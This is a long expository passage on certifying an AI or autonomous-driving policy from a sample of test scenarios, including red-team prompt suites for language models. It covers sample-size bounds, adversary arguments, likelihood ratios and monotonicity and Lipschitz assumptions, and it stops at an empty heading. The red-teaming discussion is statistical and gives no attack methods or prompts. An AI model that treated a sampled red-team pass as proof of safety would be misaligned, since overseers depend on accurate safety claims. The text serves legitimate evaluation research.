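# Certifying an AI policy on a large scenario suite without running every scenario

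## What would it mean to certify a policy on scenarios that were never run?

Before a developer releases an automated system, someone usually tests it on a list of scenarios. For example, engineers run a driving controller in simulated traffic, and a language-model company sends its model thousands of hostile prompts and grades the replies. Lengthening the list is easy because a program can write new scenarios, but running them all takes simulator time, model calls and human reading. Testers therefore often run only part of the list and then make a claim about all of it. Certification means making that claim and writing down why the results justify it.

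The *policy* is the decision rule under test, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters, if any, such as the weights of a neural network. A *scenario* is one test situation, and the *suite* is the full finite list of N scenarios that the claim covers. A *run* is one execution of the policy on one scenario, including the pass or fail verdict from the *grader*, which can be a person, program or model. Many tests also give a *margin* g(θ, s), a number for how well policy θ does on scenario s, where zero or more is a pass. If a car must stay at least two metres from other vehicles, a closest approach of 2.3 metres gives a margin of 0.3, and 1.9 metres gives −0.1, which is a failure.

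A *certificate* is a claim about scenarios nobody ran, stated with its assumptions and confidence level. "We found no failures" is not a certificate, because it describes only the scenarios someone ran.

### A suite of 100,000 prompts

Suppose the suite consists of 100,000 red-team prompts, which are written to provoke a language model into misbehaving. An unknown number K of them succeed. The auditor can run only 1,000 of the prompts.

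A suite of this size is realistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making that substance. They note that ordinary evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

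Their work also reveals a problem with the definition of K. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, and they found many prompts for which it was small but not zero. Counting a prompt as failing only when that probability exceeds some threshold can miss risk spread across many prompts. If each of the 100,000 prompts had a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, no prompt would cross any sensible threshold and K would be zero, but sending every prompt once would still produce at least one harmful reply with probability 63%.

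It is not always clear which quantity a published result refers to. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many replies were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per reply, which matters because users receive individual replies. The simplest solution, which is enough for the arguments below, is to hold the random seed constant, so that each prompt has one result and K is a definite number.

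### What the auditor might claim

The strongest claim is that every prompt passes (K = 0). A weaker one is that at most a share ε of them fails. In a suite of 100,000 prompts, an ε of 1% allows up to 1,000 failures. If ε is below one in 100,000, it allows none, and the two claims are equivalent.

A claim that the average score is above a threshold can differ from a claim about the pass rate. The two are the same if the grader gives only ones and zeros. With graded scores, however, good results on easy prompts can offset terrible results on hard ones. An average of 0.99 could come from a model that scores 0.99 on every prompt, or from one that is perfect on 99,000 prompts and scores zero on the other 1,000.

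Which claim is worth certifying depends on how severe the harm is. A low failure rate may be enough when the failures are rude replies, but it may not be when they are instructions that could kill people, because, as Jones and colleagues point out, even one failure can be catastrophic.

All of these claims differ from a report that a search for failures found some. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates falsification, the search for any example that breaks the system, from estimating the probability of failure, and ties the estimate to certification. Ten failing prompts found by a targeted search prove that K is at least ten, but they give no upper bound on K. The auditor also can't extrapolate from them to the whole suite, because the search selected for failures and its prompts are not typical.

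### The suite and the users

Even running all 100,000 prompts would show only what the model does on those prompts, and users will type others. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, the score on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

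That still assumes that the benchmark questions resemble the population. Kaur shows that without this assumption, a clean test by itself places no limit on harm in deployment. In Kaur's construction, all the harm lies in a region of prompts that the test distribution almost never visits but users visit almost all the time, so the test comes back clean and deployment is a disaster. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a self-driving car is tested on data with hardly any snow and the buyer drives only in a snowy region.

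One way to support a claim about deployment is to test on deployment traffic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this in its basic setting, drawing each test input independently from the distribution the system will face after release. The resulting certificate bounds the probability that the next session brings a kind of failure not yet seen. This bound depends on the draws coming from that distribution, which a developer can only approximate with beta tests or old user requests. A claim about the suite is more modest but easier to defend, because the auditor has the complete list of scenarios and can sample from it at random without guessing what users will type.

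### Proof and confidence

Some certificates are proofs. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (2024) deals with Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which each action leads to the next state with a stated probability. Here, a certificate is a mathematical object that guarantees that the policy has a given property, in a form that lets a computer reason about whether the guarantee is correct. If the model of the world is right, the guarantee does not depend on chance.

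Most certificates built on sampled runs are weaker than that and carry a confidence, 1−β. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) gives the usual form: over the random draw of scenarios, the probability of ending up with a failure rate above ε is at most β. The tolerance ε is the share of failures the auditor will accept, while β limits the chance that an unlucky draw of scenarios leads to a wrong certificate. "At most 1% of prompts fail, with 95% confidence" means that the procedure, applied with fresh draws to a model that breaks the 1% limit, would wrongly certify it at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that 95% of prompts pass. Nor does it mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, since that claim would require a view about the model held before the test.

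The number of sampled scenarios grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β, so requiring more confidence adds far fewer scenarios than requiring a smaller share of failures. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a β of one in ten billion adds little to the number of scenarios needed.

### A finished policy, or one still under adjustment

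An auditor who tests a finished model is certifying a fixed policy. But developers often run prompts, retrain the model to fix the failures, and then want to cite the same prompts as evidence that it is safe. Passing those prompts proves little, because the developer adjusted the model until it passed them, and a model that had memorised a refusal for each one would pass too. A guarantee for the retrained model therefore has to cover every policy that the procedure could have returned, depending on which prompts were drawn.

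Berger and Jungers call a procedure consistent if the decision it returns always satisfies every sampled constraint. Such a procedure always produces zero failures on the sample, so observing zero failures provides no new information. The simplest remedy is to hold back some scenarios for testing. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) reports certified upper bounds between 0.053 and 0.204 on its benchmarks, then checks them on newly drawn cases that were not used in the certification. In every benchmark, the observed average was below the bound. This check does not prove the bounds, but it could have produced an average above them.

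A milder form of the problem affects even a fixed policy. A tester who recomputes a 95% bound after every run, and stops the first time it looks good enough, has many chances to get a good result by luck. Li and colleagues construct their bound to hold at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check it after every run and stop at any point.

### Why a clean suite costs every run

In the most ambitious case, the policy is fixed, the claim is K = 0, the auditor wants a proof, and nobody assumes anything about how results on different prompts are related. How many of the 100,000 runs does the proof require?

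A tester must run every scenario to be certain that they all pass. The reasoning is an *adversary argument*. Lovász and Young's *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties*, from lectures Lovász gave at Princeton in 1990, sets it out for yes-or-no questions in general. The tester asks an adversary for results instead of looking them up, and the adversary may answer anything as long as some possible suite fits all the answers. When the question is whether every scenario passes, the adversary's strategy is to always answer "pass".

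After 99,999 runs, the tester has seen 99,999 passes and has one prompt left. These results are consistent with two suites, one in which every prompt passes and one in which only the remaining prompt fails. Any rule for reaching a verdict from these results gives the same verdict for both suites, so it is wrong for one of them. The adversary is only a device for finding the suite that defeats the tester. That suite is an ordinary list of prompts whose results could have been fixed before testing began.

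Choosing each prompt based on earlier results does not let a tester certify K = 0 without running the whole suite. As long as every prompt passes, the only possible history is an unbroken string of passes, so any selection rule produces one particular sequence of prompts, which the tester could have written down in advance. If that sequence is shorter than the suite, it omits at least one prompt, and that prompt could fail. Adaptive choice can help only after a prompt has failed, when K = 0 is already false. Measuring the margin by which each prompt passes does not help either, since the adversary can report the same comfortable margin every time.

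Choosing prompts at random helps only a little. An auditor who runs 1,000 random prompts out of 100,000 has a 1% chance of catching a single hidden failure. No random scheme does better in the worst case, because with m runs on a suite of N prompts, some prompt has at most an m/N chance of being run, and that prompt may be the one that fails. Srivastava proves a similar bound for AI evaluation. If a hidden share ε of inputs fail, m queries find a failure with probability at most mε, even when each query is chosen using the results of earlier ones. With ten failing prompts in the suite and 1,000 queries, that is at most 10%. The proof scatters the failing inputs at random, so earlier results give no clue to where the failures are. Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive testing beats random testing on models whose failures form a pattern. Real suites probably have some pattern, since Kaur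 notes that benchmark writers produce many prompts from a modest number of templates, and that results for prompts from the same template tend to be similar.

Lovász and Young compare refuting the claim with proving it by granting the tester lucky guesses. A tester who guesses the failing prompt needs only one run to prove that the suite is not clean, but one who correctly guesses that the suite is clean still needs all N runs to prove it. Computer scientists call the number of runs needed with lucky guesses *certificate complexity*, a term that *Between the deterministic and non-deterministic query complexity* (2019) also uses.

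Some questions can be answered without checking every case. Lovász and Young ask whether a group of players includes one who would beat all the others, when any result is possible in any match. A hundred players could play 4,950 matches, but 197 are enough to answer. A knockout tournament of 99 matches leaves one candidate, who then plays the remaining opponents, at most 98 of them. One defeat rules a player out, so matches between two defeated players can be skipped. A suite where every prompt passes offers no such saving, because a pass on one prompt never makes another prompt irrelevant.

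### What the auditor can give up

An auditor can certify a policy with far fewer runs by both tolerating a small failure rate and accepting less than proof, but either concession alone saves little. Proving that at most 1% of the prompts fail takes 99,000 clean runs, because every prompt left out could fail. If only one prompt fails, catching it with 95% probability takes 95,000 random runs. With both concessions, by Kaur's count, 299 clean random runs are enough to say with 95% confidence that at most 1% fail.

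A 1% failure rate is too high for some harms. To certify a policy against them, the auditor needs a way to rule out failures in scenarios that were never run. One way is to assume a link between scenarios. For example, if a controller that holds its lane in a strong gust must also hold it in a weaker one, one successful run in a strong gust also covers the weaker gusts, provided the assumption is true. The alternative is a search that covers many scenarios without running each, such as calculating the worst margin over a whole range of wind records at once. This requires a mathematical description of the policy and its surroundings that is good enough to calculate with. Engineers often have one for a controller, but an auditor who sees only a language model's replies does not.

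## How much does a random subset prove?

The figure of 299 runs comes from a short calculation. Suppose a fixed policy fails on a share p of the scenarios, and the auditor picks scenarios at random, each pick independent of the others. A single run passes with probability 1−p, so n runs all pass with probability (1−p)ⁿ. When p is ε or more, that probability is at most (1−ε)ⁿ. The auditor wants a policy this bad to come through clean no more than a share β of the time, which means (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ β. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

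n ≥ ln β / ln(1−ε)

With ε at 1% and β at 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, which rounds up to 299 runs. A failure rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 runs, and 0.01% requires 29,956. After n runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The calculation is valid only if the grader's verdicts are correct and the scenarios are drawn at random. It doesn't depend on how the policy works or which scenarios resemble each other. An auditor who handpicks 299 typical-looking prompts can't use it, because the failing prompts may be the ones that look unusual.

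### When a run fails

The method also works when some runs fail. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, give the general version. If the auditor will accept up to k failures, n has to be large enough that a policy with failure rate ε would produce k or fewer failures with probability at most β:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

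Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. For the 1% claim at 95% confidence, the formula gives 473 runs if the auditor allows one failure and 628 if the auditor allows two.

The auditor has to choose k before starting. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 473 gives the policy two chances to pass. A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time passes this double test with probability 7.6%, rather than the 5% stated in the certificate. An auditor who sees one failure in 299 planned runs can still report a weaker limit of 1.6% instead of 1%, or 2.1% after two failures.

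### Drawing from a finite suite

In the calculation so far, the auditor could have drawn the same prompt twice. With a finite suite and a constant random seed there is no reason to allow that, since a repeat gives the same result. If K of the N scenarios fail, the chance that n different scenarios miss all of them is

C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

Once this is β or less, the auditor can rule out K or more failures. The numbers below are for the suite of 100,000 prompts, with no failures seen and 95% confidence.

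| Failures to rule out | Share of the suite | Runs needed, no repeats | Runs needed, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1% | 298 | 299 |
| 100 or more | 0.1% | 2,950 | 2,995 |
| 10 or more | 0.01% | 25,886 | 29,956 |
| 1 or more | 0.001% | 95,000 | 299,572 |

The size of the suite hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. About 299 runs support the 1% claim whether the suite holds 100,000 prompts or ten million, and a suite of 1,000 still needs 258. Avoiding repeats saves many runs only when the sample covers much of the suite. In the last row, independent draws would take three times as many runs as there are prompts, because most draws would repeat prompts the auditor had already run.

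The auditor in the running example could run only 1,000 prompts. If all of them pass, the formula lets the auditor certify with 95% confidence that at most 297 of the 100,000 prompts fail.

### Near-duplicate scenarios

Similarity between prompts from the same template does not weaken a claim about the suite itself, as long as the auditor draws individual prompts at random from the whole list, because the formula holds however the failing prompts are grouped.

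If the auditor draws whole families, for example by picking 40 templates at random and running all 25 variants of each, the 25 variants of one template provide less information than 25 unrelated prompts would. The same is true if the auditor treats the suite as a sample of all prompts of its kind and makes a claim about prompts outside it.

Kaur uses the standard correction from survey statistics. If n prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

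n / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

With 1,000 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 3.4 and the effective sample is 294, so the auditor is still five short of 299 after 1,000 runs. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample would be 40, the number of templates.

This formula is only approximate, because it corrects the variance of the measured failure rate, not the probability of a clean result. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each family has its own failure rate. In the example, such a model gives an effective sample of about 490, so the 1,000 clean runs would support the 1% claim after all. The auditor also has to get ρ from another source, because it can't be estimated from a test in which every prompt passed.

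### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

One way to interpret a clean result is as an upper limit on the failure rate. Kaur (preprint, July 2026) also considers how far the result should move someone who is undecided between two views of a model. On the worse view, the model fails at rate p_u, and on the better view, it fails at a lower rate p_s. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction.

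The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of n passes on the worse view, divided by the probability of n passes on the better one:

Λ₀ = [(1−p_u) / (1−p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the worse view by Λ₀ gives the new odds, so a ratio close to 1 changes them little. AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If the worse view is that a model fails 0.1% of the time and the better view is that it fails 0.05% of the time, a clean result has a ratio of 0.77, which lowers the probability of the worse view from 50% to 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability falls from 50% to about 7%.

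Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to change the odds by a given factor. At a rate of 1%, a clean result halves the odds of the worse view after 138 prompts and cuts them to a tenth after 458. The second number is larger than 299 because a clean result is also fairly unlikely under the better view. A model that fails 1% of the time passes 299 runs with probability 5%, and one that fails 0.5% of the time passes them with probability 22%, so the odds change by a factor of 4.5.

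Kaur then sets a ceiling on the number of prompts anyone can afford, N_max, and asks what rates are out of reach. Writing r for p_s/p_u and τ for the ratio the auditor wants, the boundary is approximately

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N_max(1−r))

If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts and needs only to halve the odds, the boundary is about one failure in 72,000. Below that rate, even 100,000 clean runs would not halve the odds, and Kaur argues that certification must rest on other kinds of evidence. The boundary depends on how many prompts a laboratory can run, so a million prompts would lower it tenfold. Kaur does not claim that the rate of any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, since those rates are largely unmeasured.

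Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, whose likelihood ratio is (1/r) × [(1−p_u)/(1−p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹. The two are equally strong evidence when the worse failure rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1−r)). For 520 prompts, this is 0.133%, or one in 750. Below that rate, the single failure is stronger evidence. At a rate of 0.01%, it provides nearly 26 times as many bits of evidence as a clean result, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds.

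Above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At 1%, Kaur puts the clean result at 3.8 bits and the single failure at 2.8. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five of the 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure is also evidence for the safer model. Whenever the worse rate is more than twice the crossing rate, both results favour the safer model, and the clean one favours it more. An auditor who wants to claim K = 0 can't use a single failure this way, because one failure disproves that claim whatever the worse rate is.

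### Eight existing suites

Kaur compares the sizes of eight published test suites with these requirements. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. The largest suite, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, would detect the difference 59.3% of the time. AdvBench would detect it 22.6% of the time, HarmBench (400 prompts) 18.7%, and XSTest (250 prompts) 14.9%.

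The suites do better at bounding one model's failure rate. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to claim a failure rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to claim one below 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have no failures on AdvBench with probability 59.4%, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, with probability 73.1%.

Kaur's audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the failure rates. Two of the suites do not measure harmful replies. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculations also treat prompts as independent trials, so suites built from templates are probably in a worse position than the percentages suggest. The paper has a single author, but a reader can check the mathematics by hand because it is, as Kaur says, elementary, though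 the assumed failure rates are harder to check.

The same likelihood ratio applies to red-teaming by experts, but Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence.

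Kaur invented these percentages as an illustration. A test is more useful the more differently safe and unsafe models behave on it, and an attack success rate alone doesn't measure that difference. To measure it, a laboratory would have to run the same campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur says laboratories routinely build models known to be unsafe but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

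### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

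In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing to a similar standard would take. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected time to the first failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

They also considered whether a developer could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs removed. If that trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

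Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars are in fact 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

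*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND calculation relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the approximation. It also has little effect on the figure of 11 billion miles, because the assumed fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to be reasonably accurate.

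Real fleets have since become large enough to test these figures. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, about 62% of the 275 million. More common failures require far less driving. By the same formula, 3.9 million failure-free miles are enough to show a match with the human rate of reported injuries. According to The Drive's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers*, a study of about 50 million Waymo miles found that the cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers.

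Simulation has also made tests easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers allow much longer tests than when they first wrote, and that doubts then shift to the test equipment and the grader. They also deny having set one numerical limit for all software; what a tester can establish depends on the system and the budget.

### Evidence from before the test

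All these numbers are calculated as if the runs were the only evidence. An auditor with other grounds for confidence in the policy needs fewer runs. Suppose the earlier evidence is worth B clean runs, meaning that for every ε the auditor assigns probability (1−ε)ᴮ to the failure rate being above ε. After n more clean runs, that probability is (1−ε)ᴮ⁺ⁿ. For the 1% claim, B + n has to reach 299, so an auditor whose earlier evidence is worth 200 clean runs needs only 99 more. The result is a probability about this particular policy, which an ordinary confidence level does not give, but someone has to justify the value of B.

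In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini applied the same kind of reasoning to hours of operation and were sceptical about how much testing could prove. With no prior belief either way, a program that has run for some number of hours without failing has an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. If the goal is a million hours and the tester can run only a thousand, the tester must already believe before the test that the program will run for close to a million hours without failing.

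Prior evidence can also support the belief that a system has no faults. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful development practices are evidence of this kind. Such evidence could help with the hardest claim in the table, K = 0. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure that the suite is clean and assigns the other 10% to exactly one failing prompt. Then 52,632 clean runs, instead of 95,000, would bring the chance of a failing prompt to 5% or less. An auditor who was 95% sure at the start would need no runs, and the certificate would rest entirely on the prior belief.

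A developer's record can give such a belief only limited support. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini use, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an expected chance of 11/12, or about 92%, of succeeding again. This assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

Experts' doubts can matter more than the failure rates they state. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* for treating confidence in such claims formally, because experts can rarely be certain of them. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a policy's failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. In the worst case, the policy always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next run is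 about 5.1%, some fifty times the stated rate. A single successful run rules out a policy that always fails, so even an auditor with strong prior evidence gains something from a small random test.

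## When does passing one scenario imply passing another?

A tester who can defend an assumption about how scenarios are related may not need to run them all. Three assumptions are common: that some scenarios are harder than others in every respect, that similar scenarios give similar margins, and that failures need only a few scenario features to occur together. If one of these assumptions is true, a limited number of runs can prove that a fixed policy passes the whole suite, with no risk of sampling error.

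### Ordering scenarios by difficulty

Suppose a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle. On a road with friction coefficient μ, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 20 metres per second, that is 26 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and 51 metres on a wet one (μ = 0.4). Higher speed, a shorter distance to the obstacle and lower friction all make the task harder. *Monotonicity* is the assumption that if a policy passes one scenario, it also passes every scenario that is no harder in any of these respects.

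With ten speeds, ten distances and ten friction levels, the suite has 1,000 scenarios. If the car passes the one with the highest speed, the shortest distance and the lowest friction, monotonicity implies that it passes the other 999.

The saving disappears if no car could pass the hardest scenario. Stopping from 30 metres per second on the wet road takes 115 metres, so failing to stop within 50 metres gives no information about the easier cases. The tester then has to find the boundary between passes and failures, which takes at most 19 runs at each friction level, or 190 for all ten. At each level, the tester starts with the lowest speed and the shortest distance. A pass implies a pass at all longer distances at that speed, so the tester moves to the next higher speed. A failure implies a failure at all higher speeds at that distance, so the tester moves to the next longer distance.

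In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) calculate the hardest passable case for simple merges and crossings. The car under test has to get through a junction ahead of an arriving car that has priority, without hitting a stationary car further on. In the hardest case, the arriving car is just far enough away for the tested car to accelerate and get there first, and the stationary car is just far enough ahead for the tested car to stop. Any manoeuvre that is safe in this case is also safe at longer distances.

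However, the policy might not choose a safe manoeuvre. Of the eight autopilots tested, five failed easier cases after passing harder ones. In the types of scenario where this happened, it affected between 1.7% and 7.3% of test cases. All four end-to-end AI autopilots failed this way, but only one of the four built from separate modules did.

Monotonicity can fail even in a simple braking model. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a car is safer starting closer to the obstacle, because its detector works better at short range. The car travels at 11 metres per second, and each second of braking slows it by 10 metres per second. To stop in time, it has to brake in the first second, and the detector sees the obstacle with probability 35% from 13 metres but only 30% from 14. When the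 later steps are included, the car stops short of the obstacle with probability 31.5% from 13 metres and 29.6% from 14.

In another of their examples, driving faster is safer. The car brakes hard within 11 metres of the obstacle and lightly beyond that, and it detects the obstacle half the time. If it starts 20 metres away, after one second it is inside the hard-braking zone at 9 metres per second but still a metre outside at 8 metres per second. The faster car has a 50% chance of stopping in time, and the slower one has a 34% chance.

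Cleaveland and colleagues use the order to simplify a model of the system before calculating its chance of staying safe. In their experiments, calculations with the simplified model did not overestimate this chance, even though the order failed in some states. Their proof that the calculations never overestimate it applies only where the order holds.

An AI model that reads text and images can pass a test under the strongest distortions and still fail under weaker ones. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. They distorted the picture in five ways and the wording of the question in five ways, each at four strengths, which gives 400 joint conditions per question. Two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under every distortion alone and under all 25 joint distortions at maximum strength. The models failed between 11% and 14% of those questions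 under some weaker combination. In one case, slight blur together with a few misread characters changed the answer from black to brown, although the strongest versions had not changed it.

Random variation in the models' replies explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them. One likely reason is that the strength of a distortion was a poor measure of its difficulty. Wan and Wang generated each level separately, so a stronger distortion of the text could affect different words from a weaker one.

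### Covering the space with margins

Monotonicity uses only the pass or fail verdict. The next assumption uses the margin too, and says that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between scenarios:

|g(θ, s) − g(θ, s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

The policy's margin is *Lipschitz continuous* if it differs by at most L · d(s, s′) between any two scenarios s and s′, where d is the distance between them and L is a fixed number called the Lipschitz constant. If the policy passes s with margin m, its margin on s′ is then at least m − L · d(s, s′), which is zero or more whenever s′ lies within m/L of s. One run therefore shows that the policy passes every scenario in a ball of radius m/L around s. If the balls from all the runs cover the whole space, the policy passes every scenario in it. Without a known L, even large margins on the tested scenarios don't rule out failures elsewhere.

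The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose each scenario has k settings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two scenarios is the largest difference in any one setting (the sup-norm). Let L be 1 and every margin 0.05. Each ball is then a cube with sides of 0.1, and ten of them fit along each dimension. Covering the whole space takes 10 runs in one dimension, 100 in two and a million in six. Fewer runs would leave gaps, because each cube fills only 0.1ᵏ of the volume.

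When the cubes fit exactly, the number of runs is (L/2m)ᵏ, so larger margins greatly reduce it. In six dimensions, a margin of 0.1 cuts the number from a million to 15,625, and a margin of 0.25 cuts it to 64.

With a finite suite, the tester has to cover only the scenarios in it, but that may not save many runs. If 100,000 scenarios lie at random in the six-dimensional cube, a run with margin 0.05 covers at most 0.1 other scenarios on average, so the tester has to run nearly all 100,000. In two dimensions, 100 well-placed runs would cover them all.

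Some settings, such as a roundabout and a motorway, have no useful distance between them. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) therefore defines the volume of a scenario space as the product of the continuous ranges and the number of discrete combinations. Each combination needs its own cover, so twenty road layouts would raise the two-dimensional count from 100 to 2,000. The paper measures progress by the share of the volume that testers have verified. Even when that share is 90%, more than 10% of the suite could fail, because the suite's scenarios may be concentrated in the unverified tenth.

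### Finding L

The guarantee holds only if L is at least as large as the steepest rate of change anywhere in the space. An overestimate is safe but requires extra runs. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) assumes a known upper bound on L and notes that people rarely know the exact value for a practical black-box problem.

One way to get a valid L is to derive it from equations. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) does this for a partly unknown system, but only after making assumptions about it. For neural networks, *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) lists several methods that calculate a provable upper bound, including interval analysis and semidefinite programming. These methods need the network's weights, which an outside auditor of a language model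 may not have.

Such a bound is often far too high. One reason, which *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) describes, is that a single L for the whole space must be large enough for the region where the margin changes fastest, even if it hardly changes elsewhere. The bound can also grow with each step the policy takes. Suppose a policy acts for 50 steps in a simulator, and the tester can prove only that each step enlarges a difference between two scenarios by at most 10%. The difference could then grow by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. With L = 117 and margins of 0.05, the cover takes about 1,170 runs in one dimension and nearly 1.4 million in two.

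Estimating L from the runs instead, by taking the steepest slope between any two of them, gives only a lower bound. Suppose a tester makes ten runs along one dimension, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and each has a margin of 0.05. The estimated L is zero, which would mean that a single run covers the whole range. Yet the tester could get the same ten results if the margin fell to −0.05 at 0.10, halfway between the first two runs, and the true L would then be at least 2.

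*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the general point that a partial sample can give a lower confidence bound on L but not an upper bound, because L is the largest slope over the entire space. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers the worst case, in which the steepest slope occurs at one point. Measuring it requires two samples close to that point, on opposite sides of it and roughly in line with the slope. The number of random samples needed to get such a pair rises exponentially with the number of dimensions.

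Some methods add a confidence level to the estimate. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses (1/ε) ln(1/δ) sample points so that, with probability 1−δ, the estimate holds for all but a share ε of cases. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, that is 300 points, almost the same number as the 299 clean runs that support the 1% claim directly. The tester still cannot claim K = 0, because the estimate may be too low in the remaining 1%.

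Estimating L from a small sample doesn't prove that the Lipschitz assumption holds, though researchers sometimes treat it as proof. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, concludes that its Lipschitz assumption holds in that setting after examining 20,000 of 12.9 million trajectories, or 0.15%. The paper's score can also be the share of listed risks that a trajectory avoids. With a finite list, that share changes in jumps, so over a continuous range of trajectories it has no finite L unless it is constant.

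However, test runs can disprove a proposed L. If the results of two scenarios differ by more than L times the distance between the scenarios, L is too small. An engineer who derives L from equations can use test runs to look for mistakes in the derivation.

### Failures that need only a few factors

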